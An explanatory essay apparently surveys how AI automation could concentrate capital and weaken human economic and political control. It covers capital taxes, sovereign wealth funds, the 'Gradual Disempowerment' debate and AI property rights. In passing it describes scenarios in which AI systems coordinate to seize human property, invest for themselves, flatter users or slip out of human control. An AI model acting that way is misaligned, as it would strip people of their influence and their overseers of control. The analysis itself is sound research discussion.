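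A carpenter gets little use out of a third hammer. When the number of hammers grows faster than the number of carpenters, the rent on each hammer falls and a carpenter's time becomes more valuable. If owners go from 100 hammers to 200 and the weekly rent on each drops from $10 to $4, their total weekly income falls from $1,000 to $800. Saving by the rich has therefore tended to raise wages and limit its own effect on inequality. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

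If robots can do any job, they can produce goods without human workers. Owners can then double the number of robots without making each one much less useful, so their income roughly doubles too. Capital's share of income approaches 100%, as in Restrepo's model. Saving by the rich no longer raises other people's pay, and no market force pushes the rich's share of income back down.

### Patient owners pull ahead

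Suppose two groups of people both earn 10% a year on their wealth in a fully automated economy. The spenders start with 90% of all wealth and reinvest half of their income, so their wealth grows by 5% a year. The savers start with 10% and reinvest 90% of their income, so theirs grows by 9%. Their holdings become equal after t years, where

90 × 1.05ᵗ = 10 × 1.09ᵗ

This gives a t of about 59.

| Year | Spenders' wealth | Savers' wealth | Savers' share |
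|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 30 | 389 | 133 | 25% |
| 59 | 1,601 | 1,615 | 50% |
| 100 | 11,835 | 55,290 | 82% |

After 100 years, the spenders have more than 130 times their original wealth. But they own less than a fifth of the economy, and the savers can outbid them for land or for control of a company. If production still needed workers, the savers' extra machines would push returns down and wages up, which would slow the fall in the spenders' share.

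The savers would catch up after only 41 years if they earned 12%. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep earning better returns, partly because many fast-growing companies are private and sell shares only to large investors. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. But Trammell later told Patel that ordinary people can still buy most of the market fairly easily, and that AI might make it cheaper for companies to go public. The difference in saving is therefore a stronger reason than returns to expect concentration.

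Spendthrift heirs used to break up large fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect this to become rarer as people live longer and more families use trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital. US foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year, but a foundation that earned 10% would keep growing.

Now suppose the patient holder is a fund run by AI agents. It never needs to spend its savings on retirement or children. If it could reinvest everything it earned, its capital would match the spenders' in 47 years. If its beneficiaries can withdraw money or change its instructions, the fund is a long-term way for them to save. If a trust deed prevents them from doing either, half of the economy's capital could serve no living person's wishes, even though humans would still legally own all of it.

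Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, finds it odd that Trammell and Patel discuss charitable trusts as future owners but not AI systems. He expects the best returns to go to the AI systems instructed to seek them, so those systems would eventually own nearly everything if the law let them keep the money. Nobody has yet shown that an AI-run fund could earn 10% a year for decades, but the example needs only ordinary returns and a fund that never stops reinvesting.

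### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, progressive, worldwide tax on capital is essentially the only way to keep ownership from concentrating. In the example, once the two groups had equal wealth, a government could keep them equal by taking about 3.7% of the savers' wealth each year and nothing from the spenders.

The tax would have to be worldwide because machines can move more easily than people. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax. If he earns 5% a year and invests all his returns in the other country, that country will hold twice as much of his capital as the higher-tax one after about eight years. At a return of 100% a year, this takes seven months. Trammell and Patel also worry that a tax haven could attract so much capital that it outgrew the countries trying to punish it.

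Taxing land avoids this problem because land can't be moved abroad. But Trammell and Patel estimate that all natural resources together earn only about 5% of total income, so a land tax couldn't do much to limit inequality. They particularly favor taxes on large inheritances. People tend to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about their own future spending, so an inheritance tax should reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would.

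Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that the argument skips the most likely outcome. Machines might replace workers easily enough for capital's share of income to rise from 30% to 70%, and the share might then stop rising. Labour's share would vanish only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in every task or capital kept outgrowing wages forever, and Albrecht considers both conditions extreme. Yet inequality could be severe long before labour's share reached zero, because if capital took 70% of income, people with no capital would be sharing the other 30%.

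Albrecht also argues that fast progress discourages investment because it makes machines obsolete. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, and savers might want another 3% for waiting. A $100 machine would then have to earn $33 a year, and capital would stop growing once the next machine earned less than that.

However, much of the 30% is obsolescence rather than wear, and obsolescence slows accumulation less than Albrecht suggests. If a machine loses $25 of its value because an equally good one will cost $75 next year, it can still do as much work as before. Next year's investor needs to earn 33% on only $75, or about $25, so the income each machine has to earn keeps falling.

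His objection to the tax itself is stronger. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% after tax, and the government takes half of their return. They will then build only machines that earn at least 10% before tax. The economy ends up with fewer machines, each worker produces less, and wages fall. A global agreement would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but not from spending it instead of saving.

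A tax on capital income could reduce workers' wages by more than it raises in revenue. This happens in Barnett's production function without land, if machines don't wear out and savers always require the same after-tax return. When workers receive two thirds of income, a 20% tax on capital income eventually cuts wages by about 11%, and giving workers all of the revenue would replace about 85% of what they lost. When workers receive 30% of income, the same tax cuts wages by about 41%, and the revenue replaces 68% of the loss.

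This problem fades once automation is complete. In Restrepo's model, wages then no longer depend on the amount of compute, so taxing its owners would slow growth without lowering wages. The tax would also fall mainly on owners if they kept saving whatever return they earned, as the tycoons Patel worries about might. Albrecht's warning therefore matters most for the next few decades, while most families still rely on wages and most savers still respond to returns.

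### Would the law keep protecting owners?

Trammell and Patel assume that shareholders' claims will still be honored after machines have taken over production. Mowshowitz thinks this assumption is unwise, especially in an essay that proposes heavy taxes on property. Groups with a lot of wealth and little power have often had their wealth taken, and he thinks people could become such a group. AI systems might coordinate to take human property while continuing to respect each other's claims.

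Ben Thompson has similar doubts. In *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his newsletter Stratechery, he finds it implausible that AI could do everything better than people while remaining under human control and the property laws of 2025. He considers it more realistic that people would lose control of such AI altogether. If they kept control and goods became abundant, he expects that people's ideas about property would change considerably. He also asks whether owning robots would matter to someone whose every material need was met. It might not affect her comfort, but it would affect her influence, because without robots of her own she would depend on whoever owned them.

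Some form of property law would probably survive, because companies and AI agents need to know who owns what before they can trade. But particular claims could still be abolished. One to two centuries ago, most Western countries abolished fee tails, which kept estates within a family, and private property survived. A future government could likewise enforce contracts between companies while cancelling small shareholders' dividends. It might have less reason to protect those shareholders if it no longer depended on their work.

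### Would owners still decide anything?

Trammell and Patel expect AI systems to make investment decisions and to give equally good advice to everyone who pays the same fee. Suppose an owner's AI system recommends selling a chip factory to buy a company whose product she doesn't understand. If the advice is good and she refuses it, her wealth will grow more slowly than that of owners who accept such advice. After this happens a few times, she will probably stop refusing.

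She can still tell the system to avoid weapons makers, pay her 5% a year or support her town's theatre. These instructions shape the economy only if she gives them and can check that the system follows them. She could notice that her dividends had stopped without understanding every purchase, but she would find it harder to notice that the system was voting her shares in ways she would dislike.

Someone who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* left a more pessimistic comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. The commenter expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero, because fast technological change creates new kinds of capital that AI systems will understand better than people do. But an AI system's better understanding helps its owner as long as the system works for her. She would lose her wealth this way only if the AI systems she dealt with invested for themselves or served her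 badly.

### Payments and shares for everyone

Government cash payments can start as soon as a law takes effect, but they give people income without any say over production. Mowshowitz argues that a very small tax could make everybody rich if the economy became productive enough and people could still enforce the tax. Imas told Patel that he worries about people depending on a cheque from whoever is in power. Today, most adults can earn a living from their labour even if the government dislikes them.

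Imas thinks shares for every citizen would be safer, because people would own them as property. A government can tax or confiscate shares too, so owning them would reduce the risk without removing it. Shares also take longer to help, since a new portfolio earns little in its first six months. A family that sold its shares in a bad year might never earn enough to buy them back. Trammell and Patel suggest the state might have to limit how quickly people can spend their capital.

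Somebody also has to choose which companies' shares citizens get. Patel points out that citizens could receive stakes in Anthropic, and then an unknown robotics company could take over its markets. Trammell would prefer the government to use a broad tax, perhaps on consumption, to buy shares for everyone instead of seizing stakes in whichever companies are famous. This would spread the risk, but it wouldn't give each citizen much influence. According to Mint's *Safety net cue*, Elon Musk said he intended to give every child in America one share in SpaceX. One share carries very little voting power, and even millions of small shareholders can influence a company only if they vote together.

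### Wealth funds

A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government holds for its citizens. Alaska built one from oil revenue, and it paid each eligible resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. State politicians set the dividend each year, so it can fall even if the fund does well.

In an April 2026 paper, OpenAI proposed a national fund for the United States. AI companies would provide part of the starting capital, and citizens would receive the returns directly (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also named itself in the paper as one of the few firms where the gains from AI might concentrate, according to The Decoder.

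Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June. He wants the public to own half of the big AI companies, Hale (2026) reports in *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us*. President Trump also said that month that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*). By July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its shares (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*).

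Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, describe a plan by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for six large AI companies to give the government 5% each, worth about $800 billion. They also put Norway's fund at $2.2 trillion. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, gives $7 trillion for Sanders's proposal. Dividing these sums by population shows roughly what they could pay if each fund distributed 4% of its value a year:

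| Fund | Value per citizen | Payment per citizen per year |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's plan | $2,300 | $90 |
| Sanders's plan | $20,000 | $800 |
| Norway's existing fund | $390,000 | $16,000 |

Norway uses its fund's returns to support the government budget rather than sending people cheques. Nobody could live on the payments from either American plan at today's share prices. Even if AI companies became ten times as valuable, Altman's plan would pay about $900 a year, slightly less than Alaska's dividend in 2025. Hill and Menke add that Altman's plan would use up the shares over time, whereas Norway's fund is permanent.

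The plans would differ more in how much influence they give the government. A 5% stake would give it little say in a company, but half of the shares could give it control. Citizens would then influence AI companies through elections instead of shareholder votes. This could work well if the government listened to them, but officials would also regulate companies whose profits they wanted to protect.

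The US government already faces that conflict. It has acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to an analysis by the think tank Cato Institute cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A Cato analyst compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams, and says it acquired these holdings without approval from Congress. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may see government ownership as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition.

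Other countries have begun to consider similar funds. In August, *A Piece of the Machine* by Byrne (2026), a British member of parliament, called for a National AI Dividend Fund. Malaysia's prime minister has asked two ministries to study one, but the government hasn't said who would pay for it or who would qualify (Lowyat.NET, *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*). Countries without large AI companies would have to buy foreign shares or tax foreign firms' local business.

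Anthropic set up its own fund in October. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) commits 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. The fund might donate to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, perhaps including workers harmed by AI. Anthropic says this commitment and earlier pledges by its founders and employees will direct about 20% of its shares to the public good, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so the people it pays will have no vote on how it spends the rest of its money.

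### Taxes for an economy with low wages

Most governments depend heavily on taxing wages and consumer spending. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask what governments should tax instead as AI takes over more of the economy. While people remain the main consumers, taxes on consumption could replace much of the revenue from taxing wages. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) add that governments should distinguish AI services for consumers from AI that businesses use to produce other things. For example, a family's AI tutor might be taxable, but an AI system that designs turbines for a factory would not be.

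A flat consumption tax can pay for a basic income without discouraging saving. But in the example of the spenders and savers, it would do nothing to stop ownership from concentrating, because the savers would still reinvest 90% of their income. Trammell and Patel therefore prefer to redistribute capital itself, even though that would slow growth more. They see little point in keeping private property in an automated economy unless it keeps power spread among many people, since otherwise the state could just as well own everything and share out the income.

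Consumption taxes would also raise too little if AI systems came to use most of what the economy produced. For that case, Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing the resources that the systems accumulate, which they compare to harvesting. Suppose the systems hold $100 billion and their holdings grow by 10% a year. A government that takes $10 billion every year keeps the holdings at $100 billion. If it instead takes 5% of the holdings after each year's growth, it collects only $5.5 billion in the first year, but annual revenue passes $10 billion after about 14 years. The best tax rate therefore depends on how willing people are to wait for revenue.

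But citizens lose influence by waiting. At the lower rate, the systems' holdings double about every 16 years. Citizens who waited would collect more money in the long run, but from systems that kept getting richer, and the citizens' tax office would have to stay strong enough to collect it.

### Property that machines cannot buy

In Korinek's model, the danger to people comes from competition for land and energy, so in 2018 he proposed two more direct protections. One is a subsistence income, a regular payment large enough to live on. Better technology could make this income cheaper to provide, but the payment would have to rise if machines bid up the price of food.

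The other option is to reserve some property for humans. A country might, for example, bar companies run by AI agents from buying certain farmland. People could then grow food there no matter how much data centre companies would pay for the land. As long as the law held, the land would be more reliable than cash.

Their influence would depend on the exact restriction. If the owners could lease the land to a data centre company, they would earn rent and could turn away tenants they disliked. If the law banned leasing as well, they could feed themselves but would have nothing to bargain with. The difference could become very large, since Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to go to the owners of natural resources if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world.

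## Could people lose economic control even if AI systems do as they are told?

A law that reserves farmland for people protects them only while they can get a government to enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose that ability even if every AI system follows the instructions of the company or ministry that runs it. Companies and ministries would need people less and less, so people's influence would shrink.

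Researchers call an AI system aligned if it does what the people it works for want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to institutions too, so an economy is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. Much of the disagreement is about whether aligned AI systems would keep institutions aligned.

### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people fairly well partly because institutions need people. Governments, for example, have needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, think this need made governments more responsive. Even a dictator needs police who will obey him, so people have some influence in places where they cannot vote.

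AI could remove this dependence by doing the work and generating the tax revenue. If AI systems also run the ministries and the police, there would be no human officials or officers left who could refuse an order.

Competition then makes it hard to keep people in charge. A firm with human managers may lose customers to a faster one, and a government with human officials may fear falling behind a rival country. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that this would happen even in a society that loved humans. For example, once machines perform surgery more safely than people do, a hospital that insists on a human surgeon looks reckless.

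Finally, economic power spreads into politics and culture. AI companies can use their profits to lobby for weaker rules or to buy media companies. Using one institution to correct another may also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government for their living, but the government needs almost nothing from them. Duvenaud expects many people to campaign full-time for larger payments, which would give officials a reason to limit their influence.

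Culture matters because AI could remove a limit on the spread of harmful ideas. Communities that adopted such ideas tended to fail, which kept the ideas from spreading further. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. AI systems don't need healthy human followers, so they could keep repeating an idea however badly it served people. One such idea might be that people waste resources that morally superior virtual beings could use.

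### Why firms would hand over decisions

Kulveit and colleagues expect four pressures to push people to delegate decisions to AI. The most obvious is competition, since AI systems may eventually choose suppliers and investments faster and better than people can. Another is scale, since a human purchasing manager needs years of experience, but a company with one good AI purchasing agent can run a thousand copies for the price of the compute. Investors will therefore favour companies that rely on agents.

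Gaps in regulation can lead employers to replace workers with AI even when the AI costs no less than the workers' salaries. Suppose a clerk earns $50,000 and her employer also pays $5,000 in social contributions. Replacing her with an agent that costs $53,000 and requires no contributions would save the employer $2,000. Governments could close this gap by taxing the agent, but they can do little about another advantage of AI, which is that software is easy to copy.

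People may also lose economic control because they invest less in human skills. If students expect AI to do accountancy, fewer of them train as accountants, and firms that can't find accountants buy AI systems instead. People can also lose skills they already have. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a finding about endoscopists who had used AI for 12 weeks to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. When they went back to working without AI, their detection rate was 21% lower.

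The same paper contains a model in which people learn by practising and forget what they don't practise. Human skill holds up until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale, then collapses. In the model, having people do 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of their skill. These figures come from equations rather than workplace data, so the exact numbers deserve little trust, but a firm could easily try having its staff do some tasks without AI.

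### A kitchen company hands over its decisions

Suppose a family owns a company that makes kitchens. Each year it has $20 million in sales, spends $10 million on materials and makes a profit of $1 million. Its rivals start using AI purchasing agents that cut the cost of materials by 4%, and they pass the saving on to customers. If the family keeps its human buyers and matches those prices, its profit falls to $600,000, so it starts using an agent too. The owners can still easily step in to cap the size of orders, ban a supplier, or put the buyers back in charge, though this last option would cost about $400,000 a year.

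The agent then takes on hiring, at first screening applicants and later making the offers. It doesn't replace the old buyers when they retire, because the company no longer needs buyers. The owners can overrule any appointment, but after a few years nobody at the company has ever negotiated with a timber merchant. To take purchasing back, the family would have to recruit buyers and accept perhaps two years of expensive mistakes while they learned.

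Then the owners ask the agent about strategy, and it recommends switching from kitchens to cabinets for data centre servers, which would raise annual profit from $500,000 to $3 million. The family likes making kitchens and can refuse, because competition only forces a company to cover its costs. But if cheaper rivals turned the $500,000 profit into a $1 million loss, the family would have to switch products, close the company or use up its savings.

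A company with many shareholders would have less freedom to overrule its AI systems. In 80,000 Hours' summary of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, boards do this and the share price plummets because the systems had a much better strategy. Another investor could then buy the company cheaply and do what its AI systems had recommended.

As long as the agent stays within its authority, the family can still replace the directors, switch to another AI supplier, sell the company or withdraw its profits. The family has lost most of its say over what the company makes, but it still has a claim to the earnings.

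The change could also be faster. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms sometimes reduce their human share gradually, as the family does. In other cases, every firm is either all human or all machine, and a small improvement in AI can put the human ones out of business. If human firms make a cabinet for $100 and machine firms' cost falls from $101 to $99, all the human firms could close. Anyone who planned to intervene once human firms began to struggle might get very little warning.

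### From lost influence to poverty

Relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but control a shrinking part of the economy, could be hard to notice. Suppose output grows a hundredfold while people's share of income drops from 100% to 5%. They would have five times as much income as before, but the other 95% of total income would not be theirs.

This becomes absolute disempowerment if the price of necessities rises faster than people's incomes. If demand from data centres raises the price of land and energy until food costs 20 times as much, someone whose income has risen fivefold can buy only a quarter of the food they used to. People could have too little to eat even if entertainment were nearly free. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people need to survive, because serving AI systems pays better.

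Either condition might be reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. The kitchen company could train new buyers in two years, so its case would not count as permanent.

### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies similar reasoning to governments. In political science, a rentier state is a country whose government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens' work. Its rulers gain little from educating people, so they may spend only enough to extract and export the oil. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to give governments and companies a similar reason to neglect people. They think this "intelligence curse" would be stronger than the oil version,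 because oil runs out and still needs some human workers.

Norway is a counterexample. Its government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, yet its people are among the best off in the world. Drago and Laine attribute this to institutions. Norway was a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and they cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

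They contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, where almost three quarters of people live on less than $2.15 a day. But the Congolese government gets about a third of its revenue from mining, close to Norway's share from oil, so dependence on resources alone can't explain the difference. One commenter on the series objects that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that good institutions prevented the resource curse.

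Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match. Both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that such differences arise because rulers who have reason to fear a revolt build welfare states, while those who feel safe keep the money.

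On this account, Omanis did well because their ruler needed peace, not because he needed their labour. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can take back what he has granted, and that AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolts hopeless. That is plausible, but it means the danger depends on automated policing at least as much as on automated work. There is no full historical test, because every oil state has needed human soldiers. Norway also falls short as a test because most of its government's revenue still comes from outside the oil industry.

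### Who would lose power?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages and that most could lose influence, but he doubts that everyone would. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to human owners, whose AI systems can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between copies should push wages down towards the cost of compute, and governments could tax anything above that. Power would then concentrate among a few people.

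Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, instead treats gradual loss of control as the default outcome even if alignment succeeds, and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. Neither derives his estimate from a model, so the disagreement mainly reflects different judgements about how strong competitive pressure would be.

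Davidson asks how, concretely, the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the AI companies would lose power. There are few of them, they would have truthful AI systems to warn them, and they would very much want to stay in charge. A commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues also asked for more concrete scenarios. The kitchen company shows why Davidson's question is a good one, since competition pushes the family to let an agent run the business but not to let it keep the profits.

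In a comment on Davidson's essay, Jan Kulveit argued that the person at the top of a large organisation often serves it more than they control it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, as its predecessors did in the 13th century, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. A government's AI systems must also be aligned to somebody. If they serve the state as an institution, the president may end up approving whatever they propose, but if they serve the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the systems' goals.

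Another commenter pointed out that British kings didn't lose their power peacefully. Charles I was executed after he defied Parliament, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave way knowing what had happened to them. This is a strong objection, because *Gradual Disempowerment* aims to describe a loss of control without a violent takeover. The English landed aristocracy, which the paper also mentions, is a better example. Landowners began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages, and entrepreneurs overtook them by building new industries. But many aristocrats stayed rich, so their decline resembles relative rather than absolute disempowerment.

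Kulveit also disputes that owning most of the money would let people control culture. Culture shapes what people want to buy, and he notes that anonymous social media accounts with hardly any money can influence very rich people. Davidson answers that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture. He also expects ideas that visibly harm their followers to lose status, since people will copy those who are doing well.

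### Would good advice be enough?

If people lose control slowly, they have time to notice and respond, and AI systems can help them. An aligned AI adviser could warn a voter that a proposed law would weaken her rights, or tell the kitchen company's owners which skills they were about to lose. Davidson therefore thinks much of the work on this problem can wait until the problem begins to appear. He adds that millions of AI systems could be improving alignment in the meantime.

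Duvenaud calls such advisers the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons they might not be enough. People can all see a disaster coming and still fail to cooperate to prevent it, as they did before the First World War. Governments may also refuse to let citizens have AI systems that could organise an effective protest. Officials would then use the full versions while everyone else got restricted ones.

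Leaders don't always take good advice either. One of the paper's co-authors replied to Davidson that political leaders regularly appoint or listen to bad advisers. Another reply describes leaders who knowingly accept a bargain that gives them a hundred years of wealth and power, after which their AI systems do as they please. Anyone who refuses such a bargain risks falling behind those who accept.

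*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents an economic model of a related trap. Firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and in a large enough market they race to build AGI even though reaching it has negative expected value for them. This can be rational. For example, a firm that expects to lose $10 million by building AGI first but $50 million if a rival does will race, although both would be better off if neither built it. The model also implies that dividing the industry among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous. This supports Davidson's view that a handful of leaders could cooperate, but having few firms also gives them more power over everybody else.

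Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own position. In one version, AI companies find that customers prefer flattering assistants, stop offering truthful ones, and come to believe their own marketing, so nobody hears the warnings. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, because assistants have to be truthful about things users can check, and companies could keep truthful systems for their own use.

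He also thinks handing decisions to aligned AI might be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. That is a reasonable answer to someone who fears bad decisions, but not to someone who values self-government for its own sake.

### Were institutions ever aligned?

One might also object that economies and governments have never served people well, so AI could do less damage than the argument assumes. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, claiming only that institutions satisfy people's preferences to some degree and noting that markets still support human trafficking. Duvenaud goes further and says people already have very little control over their governments, but he thinks this makes the problem worse. In his view, Western governments have treated citizens well mainly because free and educated people produced more growth. If that reason disappears, he doesn't expect votes alone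 to keep governments treating people well.

How well people are treated doesn't depend only on whether they are needed, though. Plantation owners in the Americas depended on enslaved workers and treated them brutally, whereas governments support pensioners without depending on their work. Workers have generally done better when they could also quit, organise or vote. AI would weaken the threat to quit, but it wouldn't automatically abolish the right to vote or organise.

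Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique, that the scenario also leaves out organised resistance. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, as when lost income leads to lost political influence, which leads to more lost income. People in real societies also push back, and they may do so early, much as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can make it fail. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might vote to restrict it while they still have bargaining power. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a disruption that people's expectations of advanced AI cause before it arrives.

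His criticism makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it doesn't imply that the people who resist will win. Duvenaud himself expects gradual weakening to end in something faster, such as a coup.

### Measuring a loss of control

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. These numbers would be useful, but they measure delegation rather than loss of control. For example, two kitchen companies could use identical purchasing agents while only one still employed people who could take over the purchasing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems alone.

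*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's actual use of AI assistants. It distinguishes disempowerment from deference, since a person who follows good advice may still be getting what she wants. It also suggests that small effects on individuals could add up through competition. Workers will probably compete with colleagues who use AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If those colleagues win because they are faster, but their work reflects values they would not have expressed working alone, the economy could drift away from what people want even though a person approved every decision.

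A more direct test would be to take decisions back occasionally. The kitchen company could have people do its purchasing for one month a year and record the extra cost. If that extra cost rose from $30,000 to $300,000 over a decade, the owners would know they were losing control before they urgently needed to use it. The test would also keep some people in practice.

### The premise that carries the most weight

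Davidson and Kulveit agree that AI could take over most work and that firms would delegate to it, but they disagree about what happens to people's formal powers afterwards. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* holds only if votes, shares and laws lose their force once people can no longer back them up by withholding their labour. If those powers keep working, people can hand over nearly every task and still decide what goals the economy serves.

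The clearest evidence against that premise would be a country that got most of its revenue from AI companies, had largely automated its police and administration, and still let voters remove governments and pass laws that those companies opposed. Voters would have to keep this power through several elections, because a government might continue to respect it out of habit for a while after it stopped needing its citizens.

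Firms could provide evidence much sooner. Researchers could follow companies that had let AI systems set their strategy for ten years and see what happened when owners overruled the systems. If the owners still got their way and their companies survived about as often as others, Davidson's view would look much stronger. If owners wanted to overrule the systems but couldn't afford to, that would support Kulveit and colleagues. Researchers would have to ask the owners what they wanted, because owners also stop overruling a system when they are happy with its decisions.

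## Should AI systems share economic power with people?

If votes, shares and laws still give people control over an automated economy, people will have to decide whether to give AI systems some of that control. Today an AI agent can spend money only on behalf of someone else. A legislature could change that by giving AI systems legal personhood, the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in their own name.

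### Control, security or succession

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that humans should keep control of every AI system. They think almost any right granted to AI would lead to further rights until people were disempowered. They expect pressure for such rights to keep growing because AI systems are becoming more capable, developers make them seem human, and more people worry about their welfare.

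The case for waiting to let AI systems own property is strongest if people could not take control back. A legislature that waits too long can still pass the law later, but if it acts too early, the systems might own enough to prevent a repeal by the time it regrets the decision. Waiting also has a downside if AI systems already have interests, or if refusing them rights makes conflict more likely.

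Other people would accept a smaller role for humans as long as they were secure and richer. Barnett and colleagues expect living standards to rise even as wages collapse, and Davidson thinks aligned AI might make better decisions than people. On this view, humanity could live like the retired bus driver with her index fund. But she is secure partly because she can vote and go to court, and because younger voters expect to retire too, which gives them a reason to protect pensioners that AI systems don't have. Someone who doesn't value power for its own sake might therefore still want people to keep enough of it to protect their income.

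The economist Robin Hanson has long described advanced AI systems as humanity's descendants, who would inherit civilisation as each generation has inherited it from the last. Our biological descendants will probably also hold values that would shock us, and few people think this entitles us to control them forever. Hanson has also compared living among far more capable machines to retiring in a foreign country. A retiree there has little work to offer, so she needs the locals to respect her property more than she needs them to share her values.

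The comparison with descendants is a good reply to anyone who objects to AI successors only because their values would differ from ours. But parents know that their children can be happy or suffer. If AI systems feel nothing and the economy passed entirely to them, nobody would be left to enjoy what it produced.

### Does an AI system have interests?

Hoel and Aguirre argue that human-like rights require a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes good and bad experiences. They think the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely, though they don't rule out artificial consciousness. Even a conscious system might not qualify, because frontier AI increasingly works as a swarm of agents with no single lasting subject to hold the rights.

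Yang and Zhai doubt that chat assistants have true self-awareness, because an assistant does nothing until someone prompts it, stops when the session ends and keeps little memory. They add that different training could remove these limitations. An agent like Luna, which ran a shop for months and could search its own records, is already less limited in these ways than a chatbot, but its greater continuity isn't evidence that it feels anything.

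Philosophers also disagree about what a system needs in order to have interests. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes some who think consciousness is enough and others who also require the ability to feel pain or pleasure. On another view, having goals is enough, and things go badly for a system when something frustrates them. Goals are easier to observe than feelings, but this standard might count a vending agent's goal of making a profit as an interest.

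If every running agent had the same claim to income as a person, a company could increase its share by starting more copies, so the claims would go to whoever could pay for the most compute. A law on AI rights would therefore have to define what counts as one AI system.

### A civilisation with two authors

Yang and Zhai take a middle position. They expect most agents to remain human proxies, and they want legislators to limit how far AI replaces people in essential institutions, partly to preserve human skills. They also predict that humans and AI will "co-author" civilisation, and they make humanity's continuation an absolute rule for every AI agent.

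A proxy can be a co-author in the way a ghostwriter is, shaping the work while someone else decides its purpose. But Yang and Zhai leave open whether AI agents might become citizens or own property, and an agent with its own money and needs would no longer be just a proxy. Yet they recommend research that would let agents develop self-consciousness and needs. If that research succeeded, it would weaken their assumption that most agents will serve people.

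The absolute rule protects people less than it seems to, because humanity would continue even if ten thousand people lived on a reserve while data centres used everything else. The rule also does not protect each individual. Yang and Zhai criticise Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may never injure a human, because it would stop AI police from dealing with dangerous people.

Most of the protection would therefore have to come from the limits on replacing people, and those limits are not absolute. Legislators would weigh safety against efficiency, and they would be tempted to relax the limits if a rival country were moving faster. Yang and Zhai write that expecting restraint in such a competition may be unrealistic. Their principles are consistent if agents have no needs of their own and governments can keep enforcing the limits, but people who fear losing control doubt those conditions.

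### Why rights might prevent a conflict

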